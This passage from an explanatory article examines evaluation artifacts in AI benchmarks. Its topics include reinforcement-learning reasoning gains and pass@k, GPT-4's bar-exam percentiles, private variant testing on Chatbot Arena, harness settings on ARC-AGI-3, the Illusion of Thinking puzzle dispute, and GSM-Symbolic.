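| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | 48.1% | 45.6% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6% | 77.3% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0% | 51.6% |

Six of the seven scores fell, though three of the seven changed by less than 3 points. Tu and colleagues made seven more comparisons on other mathematics tests, and only two of those scores fell. Most of these projects advertised their AIME 2024 scores, so developers may have picked the model version or settings that happened to do best on that test, which would make its scores more likely than others to fall on a retest. The comparison also leaves out the starting models, so it covers final scores and not gains.

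The problem also occurs outside mathematics. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the untrained model scored 0.536, and models trained with two kinds of reinforcement learning scored 0.520 and 0.549. After repeating one kind of training with different seeds, they concluded that differences of this size were no more than chance. A team that had trained each version only once could have reported the 0.549 as an improvement.

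### Are the solutions new?

Even a gain that survives all these checks may not be a new ability. The model might have been able to find the right solution before, but only rarely. Researchers study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over its problems. With k = 1, it is ordinary accuracy. Both models in a comparison need the same k, because a model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. Tu and colleagues criticize comparisons in some papers where the trained model gets more attempts than the baseline.

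*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared how well models solved mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each (k = 1), but the base models solved more when allowed many attempts (large k).

| Model | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
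|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model much better at problem A but has removed its rare successes on problem B. Yue and colleagues also found that the untrained models could already produce the reasoning that the trained ones used. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve. This control shows that their method can detect new abilities.

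One objection is that a large k rewards guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would solve a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts with probability

1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 64%

Language models guess better than chance because they can rule out many answers. A base model's high pass@k may therefore include many lucky answers with faulty reasoning. Tu and colleagues cite work that gives credit only if both the answer and the reasoning are valid, and by that measure the advantage of models trained with reinforcement learning is often larger. Guessing matters less for programming problems, because a guessed program is much less likely to pass a set of tests.

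MATH-500 and AIME 2024 also have a ceiling. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report in *MATH-Beyond* that existing base models, before reinforcement learning, solve nearly all of both tests if they get 1,024 attempts. They take this as a sign that the usual reinforcement learning methods mostly sharpen abilities the models already have. But when base models solve almost everything, further training can't noticeably raise the score at that number of attempts, so these tests could not reveal a new ability. Mayilvahanan and colleagues built their benchmark to get around this limit.

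Other researchers report that longer or better-designed training does add solutions. Tu and colleagues describe ProRL, a method that trains for much longer than usual, with regular resets. It produced solutions that its developers could not get by repeatedly sampling the model before this training, and the largest gains came on tasks where that model had struggled. Tu and colleagues also cite a method that gives extra reward for correct but unlikely solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) also contradicts Yue and colleagues. Its method presents training problems in a planned order, called a curriculum.

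However, sampling can't prove that a solution is new. If 1,024 attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 0.3%. A language model that picks its words at random gives almost any text some tiny probability, so strictly, almost every solution was already possible. The dispute is about how rare a success can be before it stops counting as an ability.

For most purposes, a solution that turns up once in 1,000 attempts is not much of an ability, especially if the user cannot recognise it among the 999 failures. On the view that a system can do something only if it would reliably succeed when it tried, training that raises the rate from 0.1% to 90% has given the model a new ability, even though it added no new solution. Yue and colleagues' finding still matters for how far this training can go. If the training only strengthens solutions the model already finds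 occasionally, it will not help with problems the model never solves.

Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, most of them Qwen models released in 2024 or 2025. Leading companies have since trained far larger models with much more reinforcement learning, and the best models in 2026 reason far beyond what MATH-500 or the AIME can measure. The improvement of Qwen2.5-Math-7B when trained with random rewards is therefore no reason to doubt those later advances.

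## Misleading comparisons with people and with other models

Many reinforcement learning papers overstated their models' improvement by comparing the trained models with baselines that were too low. In this and other comparison artifacts, the score is correct but the comparison is misleading. The comparison group may be unusually weak, the score may be the best of many tries, or the two scores may come from different test conditions.

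### The top tenth of which test takers

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. The test was the Uniform Bar Exam, which is half multiple choice and half written. GPT-4 scored about 298, and most states that use the exam set the pass mark at 270.

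The organisation that writes the bar exam does not publish percentiles. VnExpress's *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who tested GPT-4 cited results from Illinois's February 2019 exam. States hold the exam in February and July, and most February candidates failed in July. They tend to score lower than first-time candidates, so GPT-4's score of 298 falls in a higher percentile in February than in July.

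Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, worked out where GPT-4's scores would rank among other groups of candidates. For July candidates, he used another Illinois chart. For first-time candidates, he assumed that scores follow a bell curve and estimated its centre and width from official averages, published score distributions and New York's pass rate.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
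|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

A percentile in a mixed group is a weighted average:

percentile = r × R + (1 − r) × F

About 23% of July candidates nationally are repeaters. GPT-4 scored higher than 62% of first-time candidates and 68% of all July candidates, so it must have scored higher than about 88% of repeaters. If 70% of February candidates were repeaters, the same answers would put GPT-4 at the 80th percentile, 12 points higher than in July. But even a group made up entirely of repeaters would put it only at the 88th. Either February candidates were weaker in other ways too, or these figures, which come from different places and years, aren't quite consistent.

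The right comparison group depends on the claim. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez said that the most accurate comparison seems to be with first-time candidates, or with those who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers.

He puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of successful candidates in one place and the 45th in another, and his other numbers fit the 45th better. His 15th percentile for essays is probably somewhat too low. To approximate the people who passed, he left out everyone who scored below 135 on the essays, which is half the overall pass mark. But states add the essay and multiple-choice scores together, so somebody with 130 on the essays and 145 on the multiple-choice questions passes.

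The essay score is uncertain. The researchers who tested GPT-4 apparently marked its essays by comparing them with good answers that Maryland had published, without the official marking guide or trained bar examiners. If they were nine points too generous, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score, which was in the 79th percentile. A prompt with worked examples raised it to the 87th, and a bare prompt lowered it to the 64th.

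VnExpress reports that the original researchers reject his conclusion. Their main finding, that GPT-4 passed, still holds because it scored 28 points above the passing mark. Most of the improvement over GPT-3.5 also holds, because GPT-3.5 was at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates. The "top 10%" claim holds only for a group in which most people had already failed the exam.

### The best of several tries

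Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants of a model once each and publishes only the highest score. Each score differs from the true one by chance, and the published score is the one that benefited most from luck.

If these chance errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a single score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5σ above the true score. The chance that all ten are below that line is 0.933^10, or about 50%. So half the time, the best of ten is at least 1.5σ too high, and the average is almost the same:

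expected best of ten ≈ true score + 1.54σ

On a 30-question test, σ is about 9 points for a model that should score 50%, so the company would report 64% on average. The bias grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.56σ for two to about 2.0σ for 27 and 2.25σ for 50.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, a user sends a prompt to two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

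Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some companies were privately testing many model variants on Chatbot Arena and could choose which one to publish. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025, in the run-up to Meta's release of Llama 4. The paper's conference version adds that Meta then published one model, which ranked second.

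The study is unclear about how much this helps. In one passage, a simulation with ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, but in another, 20 variants raised it by about 50. Arena replied that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, so the result provided no evidence about the real site. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes.

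That estimate is believable. A simple calculation for evenly matched models shows that a rating has a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes, so the best of 50 equally good variants should gain about 14 points by chance. An 11-point gain raises a model's expected share of the votes from 50% to 51.6%. With only 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 such variants would gain about 22.

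Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a small model to Arena under different names. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlap, and a 17-point difference is well within chance. But a company that publishes the better of two scores benefits from such chance differences, so the objection does not answer the criticism. The experiment shows that chance can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard, but not that it can add 100 points to a model's rating.

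The part of a rating that is due to luck shrinks as people vote on the published model. If Arena keeps the old votes, an 11-point bias from 3,000 votes falls to 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes and to about 1 point after 27,000. The bias therefore disappears in the long run, as Arena says, but it is largest at launch, when a model gets most of its publicity.

Real variants usually differ in quality, and the two sides disagree about what this means as well as about the numbers. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in Arena's defence, distinguishes picking a lucky score from picking a better model, and says that picking a better model is part of what a benchmark is for. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, the ratings were 1097 and 1059, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce. A company that publishes the higher-rated version has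 probably found the one that Arena's users prefer, and its rating would be mostly deserved.

A company that uses private tests on Arena to pick its best version does not necessarily make better models than a competitor that submitted one version and had to guess which was best. Users' preferences on Arena may also be a poor guide to quality elsewhere. Private tests give companies more of the site's prompts to train on, and Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that the gain may not carry over to human voters, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge.

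Arena and the researchers also disagree about whether the system was fair. Arena says that it published its rules on private testing in March 2024, that any developer may test models privately under them, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. The researchers disclose this and say that Cohere had tested nothing privately before they began their experiments. They found no private tests by academic labs.

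The researchers wanted Arena to publish every private score and to limit each company to, for example, three variants at a time. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that Arena's first replies didn't address cherry-picking. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still let companies test several variants and see the results privately. A model tested this way now has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. This addresses lucky scores, but readers still cannot see how many variants a company tested to get a rating.

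### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, the score for a completed level depends on how many actions the player needed:

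level score = (human baseline actions / player's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The scoring caps the credit for beating the baseline and gives later levels more weight.

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, far below the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) then reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but with a different setup and on different games. ARC Prize calculates official scores on a "semi-private" set that it does not publish, while OpenAI used the 25 public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official setup, so the new settings multiplied its score by about three, not five.

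For the same reason, the 38.3% does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Opus 5. It is unclear which set is harder, because the foundation's April paper calls the public games easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy calls them harder.

OpenAI had changed how much the model could remember. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each reply, and the official software, or harness, deleted this reasoning after every action. The model kept only a record of its moves and any brief notes in its replies. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the model could look back at no more than about 42 grids, and some levels take longer than that. OpenAI kept the private reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it. The model then produced one-sixth as many tokens. The scoring rule squares efficiency, so a level's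 score triples when efficiency rises to only about 1.7 times its earlier value, but the model also completed levels it had failed before.

OpenAI argues that a benchmark never measures a model alone, and that it uses these settings in its own products, ChatGPT and Codex. Its model had learned to work with its earlier reasoning available. The comparison with people supports OpenAI's argument, since the human testers didn't lose their train of thought after each move.

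ARC Prize argues that the official score should show how well a model handles a task nobody prepared it for. When people write their own understanding of the games into a harness, the score partly measures those people's intelligence. A shared, minimal setup also treats every company's model alike. ARC Prize tells the model in the official prompt that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn, so GPT-5.6 Sol could have written down its plans.

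As evidence, the foundation describes a harness that researchers at Duke University built while working on three of the public games. On two games outside those three, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one but left it at 0% on the other, which only 2 of 14 people had solved. The foundation concludes that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, but the 97.1% is evidence that they sometimes do. The example also concerns software built for ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI's two settings were not built for it.

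François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, accepted this distinction. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to all users. He saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found it acceptable if they report settings and costs clearly.

### When the setup is part of the ability

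If the claim is that customers can use GPT-5.6 Sol to solve unfamiliar puzzles, the test should keep the model's ordinary memory settings. Deleting its reasoning makes the low score an artifact, because customers don't have to use the model that way. The official setup is the right test of whether a model can manage with only its own notes, and for that claim, adding memory would produce the artifact.

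To support a claim that one model is better than another, a test needs either the same setup for both or the best general settings for each, though the same software can still favor one model. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether the official setup met that standard, because it may have used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

A score that a model gets with custom software supports a different claim from a score it gets without it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a harness from the chip company Nvidia took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Nvidia's engineers and Opus 5 achieved that result together, and the model's share of the credit depends on how much knowledge of the games the engineers had built into the harness.

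ARC Prize now publishes two scores, one with the standard harness and one with a harness that keeps the model's reasoning and summarises old material. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, respectively, on the semi-private games. These are the best results from six levels of reasoning effort, but choosing the best results explains little of the difference, because the scores at maximum effort were 62.7% and 98.6%.

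News reports, including The Next Web's own, nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as though the whole gain had come from the new model. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. Nobody has published GPT-5.6 Sol's score with its reasoning retained, so the gain under that condition is unknown.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

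When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, it contrasted people, who can solve 100% of the games, with leading models, which scored below 1%. These percentages measure different things. For the human percentage, a game counts as solvable if at least two people out of about ten completed it on their first try, and the foundation revised or dropped games that failed this test. Each model's percentage is the efficiency score of a single player.

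ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists people's attempts at each public game. Across all the games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have an efficiency score of 48%. The older ARC-AGI-2 has the same problem. Every task counts as solvable by people, but the online post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates that the average participant solved at most 53% of them.

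The launch comparison therefore exaggerated the gap, though a gap between 48% and less than 1% would still have been enormous. The 100% figure is good evidence that the games don't require superhuman ability, but no typical person reached it, so it is a poor standard for deciding when a model has caught up with a typical person.

To measure efficiency, the foundation uses a different human standard. It first compared models with the second-best player on each level, and later with the median player among those who completed it. With its reasoning retained, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. The median excludes people who got stuck, so Astra was compared with a stronger group than the testers as a whole.

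## Reported failures that were also artifacts

The software that deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move in ARC-AGI-3 lowered the model's score without reducing its ability. Unlike most of the errors described so far, this kind leads people to conclude that a model lacks an ability that the test kept it from showing. It is called an elicitation failure, because elicitation is the effort to get a model to show what it can do.

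Reported failures need controls for the same reason that reported successes do. A failure is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if a model with the ability would have been less likely to fail. If a test of long division allows only ten seconds per question, nearly everyone fails, whether or not they know the method. If a question has no answer, everyone fails, so the failure is not evidence of a missing ability. The best-known report of a failure in recent years included some unanswerable questions.

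### Four puzzles and a collapse

In June 2025 a team at Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The team wanted problems that they could make harder one step at a time, so they chose four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
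- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to change sides.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and each tried every puzzle size 25 times. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary versions did at least as well as the reasoning versions and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on harder puzzles, but past a certain size every model scored close to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, though they were well below their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

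### Room for the answer

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were at fault, partly because some answers were too long for the models to write out. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

To move n disks, a player has to move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move. The last column is for a hypothetical model that makes one mistake every 150 moves on average.

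| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.1% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically none |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically none |

Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write at most 64,000 tokens, so they could not list all the moves for a Tower of Hanoi with 13 or more disks. Failures at those sizes therefore don't measure reasoning ability, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed towers of more than 12 disks from "The Illusion of Thinking".

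The collapse came much earlier, at seven to nine disks, where the list of moves needs a small fraction of the token limit. Lawsen's first version seemed to explain this because it assumed that models write out the whole list so far after every move, which would use up 64,000 tokens at seven disks. After readers pointed out that models don't do this, Lawsen corrected the calculation and accepted that the collapse comes well before the limit.

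Lawsen now suggests that the models chose to cut their answers short, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Some answers may well have ended that way. But stopping early doesn't explain wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found those long before the models reached their output limit. The first mistake usually came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

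### One wrong move

A single illegal move made the whole answer count as a failure. The same all-or-nothing scoring made arithmetic ability seem to appear suddenly as models grew, and here it can make an ability seem to vanish. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks in 18.2% of its attempts and collapsed at nine. The imaginary model in the table gets almost the same results, with no loss of skill between the two sizes. It would solve nine disks 3% of the time, and in 25 attempts it would have a 43% chance of failing every time.

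Real models are less regular than this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, though it had got past move 100 with 10, so its error rate may rise with the size of the puzzle. Still, the scoring rule and the doubling of moves with each added disk are enough to explain most of the sharp drop in scores.

Shojaee and colleagues did test a related objection, that models pick words partly at random, so a longer answer is more likely to be spoiled by chance. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes the randomness, and its performance collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This is weaker evidence against the objection than it looks, because a model can still make mistakes without randomness. Each tower size is also a single puzzle, so repeated attempts at temperature zero should produce nearly the same answer, and the result for each size amounts to about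 one attempt.

The scoring is fair for testing whether these models could be trusted to carry out a long procedure by themselves, but misleading for testing whether reasoning breaks down at a threshold. It also cannot explain failures on short puzzles. Models collapsed on a Checker Jumping puzzle that takes 24 moves, and they made their first mistake as early as move 4 in an 11-move River Crossing puzzle.

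### Puzzles without a solution

River Crossing had a worse fault, because its puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution. A boat with two seats can get at most three pairs across and a boat with three seats at most five, while a boat with four or more seats can get any number across. Shojaee and colleagues used three seats for every puzzle with more than three pairs, and counted failures on the impossible puzzles against the models. Lawsen adds that models lost marks for recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but gives no example of this happening.

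The revised paper only uses puzzles with up to five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues explain that larger puzzles need a four-seat boat, which changes the structure of the problem. They say their finding stands because most models already failed at three pairs. The three-pair puzzle is solvable, so their reply is sound for the models that failed there.

The reported failure does not extend to reasoning models in general. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles. It had little trouble with two-seat boats, which can carry at most three pairs across. It also got 100 pairs across with a four-seat boat, in up to 200 moves. With four seats, the solver can repeat one pattern, so this success shows accuracy over a long sequence more than skill in planning. Gemini did worst with five pairs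 and three seats, the largest solvable puzzle for a three-seat boat, where very few sequences work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and plotting accuracy against it could not show where reasoning begins to fail.

Blocks World had a smaller mismatch between the prompt and the grader. According to Lawsen, the prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the grader accepted any solution, which is much easier to find. A model that followed the instructions would have spent effort looking for the shortest solution without improving its score. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest solution.

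### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, instead of the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 succeeded with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give an accuracy figure.

This shows that the models knew the method, or had at least memorised a program that appears in many textbooks. But Shojaee and colleagues had already found that models given the algorithm in the prompt still failed at about the same puzzle size, so knowing the method was not the obstacle. The models could state the procedure but could not follow it by hand for hundreds of steps without a mistake. Lawsen calls following the steps typing, and Shojaee and colleagues call it reasoning. Many people who understand long multiplication would also make a mistake somewhere in 255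 lines of it, though they would probably check their work.

To avoid requiring long answers, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, which is good evidence that output length was not the main problem. However, a single bad move still ended the attempt, and the model now also had to work out the next moves from a half-finished position.

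In a second version of the retest, two copies of Gemini took turns and began to struggle at only four disks. Their moves were mostly legal, but they went back and forth without making progress. If the researchers had tried only this version, they might have reported that Gemini's performance collapsed at four disks, even though a single copy could solve puzzles with more.

The part of the original finding that still holds is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The Claude, DeepSeek and OpenAI models of early 2025 often made mistakes in long procedures, and they failed some short puzzles that another model from the same year could solve.

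### Counting in a shuffled alphabet

When a model scores lower on a modified test, such as the two-copy version of the Hanoi test, the score alone doesn't show why. The change may have disabled a shortcut the model relied on, or it may have added a new demand that makes a model fail even though it has the ability being tested.

One dispute concerned letter-string problems, such as what "i j k l" should become if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e". The natural answer is "i j k m", and harder versions require applying the rule to groups of letters or to reversed sequences. The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such problems to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that GPT-3 performed at a human level.

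Critics suspected that GPT-3 was reproducing patterns from its training data. *Response* (2023) describes tests of people and GPT-3 on modified problems, some with larger steps between letters and some with a shuffled alphabet. GPT-3 did badly on the modified problems, which suggested that it had relied on the familiar alphabetical order.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that language models can solve the altered problems too, and objected that these problems also required counting. For example, if the alphabet begins "x b k d r m" and "x b k d" becomes "x b k r", then "b k d r" should become "b k d m". The analogy is as easy as before, but the solver can no longer recite the next letter and has to find its place in an unfamiliar list. With steps of two or three letters, the solver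 also has to count along the list. A model could therefore understand the analogy perfectly and still answer incorrectly because it lost its place in the list.

One way to decide between the explanations is to give people the same items. The critics did this and used the human results to confirm that their problems were valid. The altered theory-of-mind stories that people also failed show why this check is necessary. But human success shows only that an item has a sensible answer, not that the added demand is small for a model. Finding a place in a list may be much harder for a language model than for a student, who can run a finger along a printed alphabet.

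The other way is to test the added demand alone. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses both methods. It gave people and GPT models problems with the same altered alphabets, and also checked whether the models understood the basics of the new task.

Such a check makes the counting objection testable. Suppose that a model names the next letter in the shuffled alphabet correctly 95% of the time, and that an analogy needs four such steps. If it understands analogies and its errors are independent, it should score about

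0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

A score of 78% would leave little of the drop for a shortcut to explain. A score of 40% would mean that most of the drop has another cause, and reliance on familiar strings would be a leading candidate. Without the check, people on either side can interpret any score as support for their view.

### New numbers in old questions

Several members of the Apple team had made a similar claim eight months before their puzzle study. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of the set, each with new names and numbers. Another test, GSM-NoOp, added a remark that sounds relevant but should not change the answer. They tested 25 models and suggested that current models cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

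| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-trained) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |

The drops in the third column are mostly modest, and whether they are larger than chance would explain depends on the test. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the average of the 50 new sets with the original score as if the original score were exact. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on the 50 sets have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so their average is accurate to about 3.4/√50, or half a point. Its drop of 5.9 points is very large by that measure. But the original questions are also just one set, and a single set's score typically differs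 from the average by 3.4 points. Measured against that spread, the drop is 1.7 standard deviations, which chance would produce about one time in twelve. Gemma 2 9B's drop is 2.6 standard deviations, which chance would produce much less often.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts) used a stricter test and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, while one did significantly better. Two of those four results also look doubtful because the original table gives Gemma 7B and its instruction-trained version exactly the same score on the new questions, and does the same for the two versions of Llama 3 8B. Somebody probably copied the wrong row. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but reply that extensive statistical testing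 would add little to their paper's main point.

The stricter test is too strict, though, because it doesn't account for each new question being a variant of an old one. Pairing the questions this way makes the comparison more precise. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models with a method that takes the pairing into account, and eight showed a significant change. Chance alone would produce about one, so the effect is real for some of these models, but most show no clear sign of it.

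### Harder sums

For the models that did get worse, the new questions may have been harder. Ivanova and colleagues looked at the only template the paper prints in full, which is about a collection of toys. The original question had 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. The template allowed 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 bouncy balls, so it could not have produced the original question.

They then tested the effect of larger numbers alone by giving two models plain additions with numbers of different lengths. From the results, they estimated how often each model would get all three sums in the toy question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, larger numbers lowered the estimate from 86.6% to 82.1%. That 4.5-point loss is about three-quarters as large as the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark, though the estimate is based on only one of the benchmark's hundred templates. For Llama 3 8B Instruct,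 the loss was under one point.

Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers in the new questions were larger overall, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had denied. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for this difference, four of the eight significant changes were no longer significant. They also asked the models to write a short program so that a computer could do the arithmetic. With these prompts, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect on accuracy.

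With only 100 templates, a drop that loses statistical significance may still be real. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, got worse only under the original prompt, and arithmetic with larger numbers explained little of their decline. Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation for it than patterns learned from the training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues' explanation therefore holds for some of the drop, in a few small models from 2024.

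### Five smaller kiwis

The statistical objections do not apply to the last column of the table. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse when the question included an irrelevant remark.

In the paper's best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. This looks like a real mistake, since the size of a kiwi doesn't affect the count.

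Another example is less clear. Somebody buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each, and the question asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The expected answer is $60. Two OpenAI models excluded the donated items and answered $39. That is wrong if the question is about the purchase, but a reader might reasonably take the "if" clause to mean that the donation affects the answer.

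*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, an online post from 2026, tests whether ambiguity of this sort explains the drop. Apple had not released the questions, so the rerun used 945 new ones with remarks written by Claude Opus 4.6. On the full set, models lost about as much accuracy as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then removed the questions whose remarks it judged relevant, leaving 117. One removed question included a remark that three of a player's baskets had been worth two points, not three, which changes the total. On the remaining questions, accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

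With 117 questions, a score near 95% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a 30-point drop would have been obvious. The rerun also included the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so progress since then cannot be the whole explanation.

The filter is the weak point, because a language model decided which remarks were ambiguous and may have removed the ones that mislead language models. A second, more lenient model kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the result was the same. That helps, but the judge was still a language model. None of these studies reports how people do on the remarks. If people also leave out the donated loaves but count the small kiwis, the original test mixed a fair item with an unfair one, and only the score on the fair items would be evidence about reasoning.

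### When the model is right and the key is wrong

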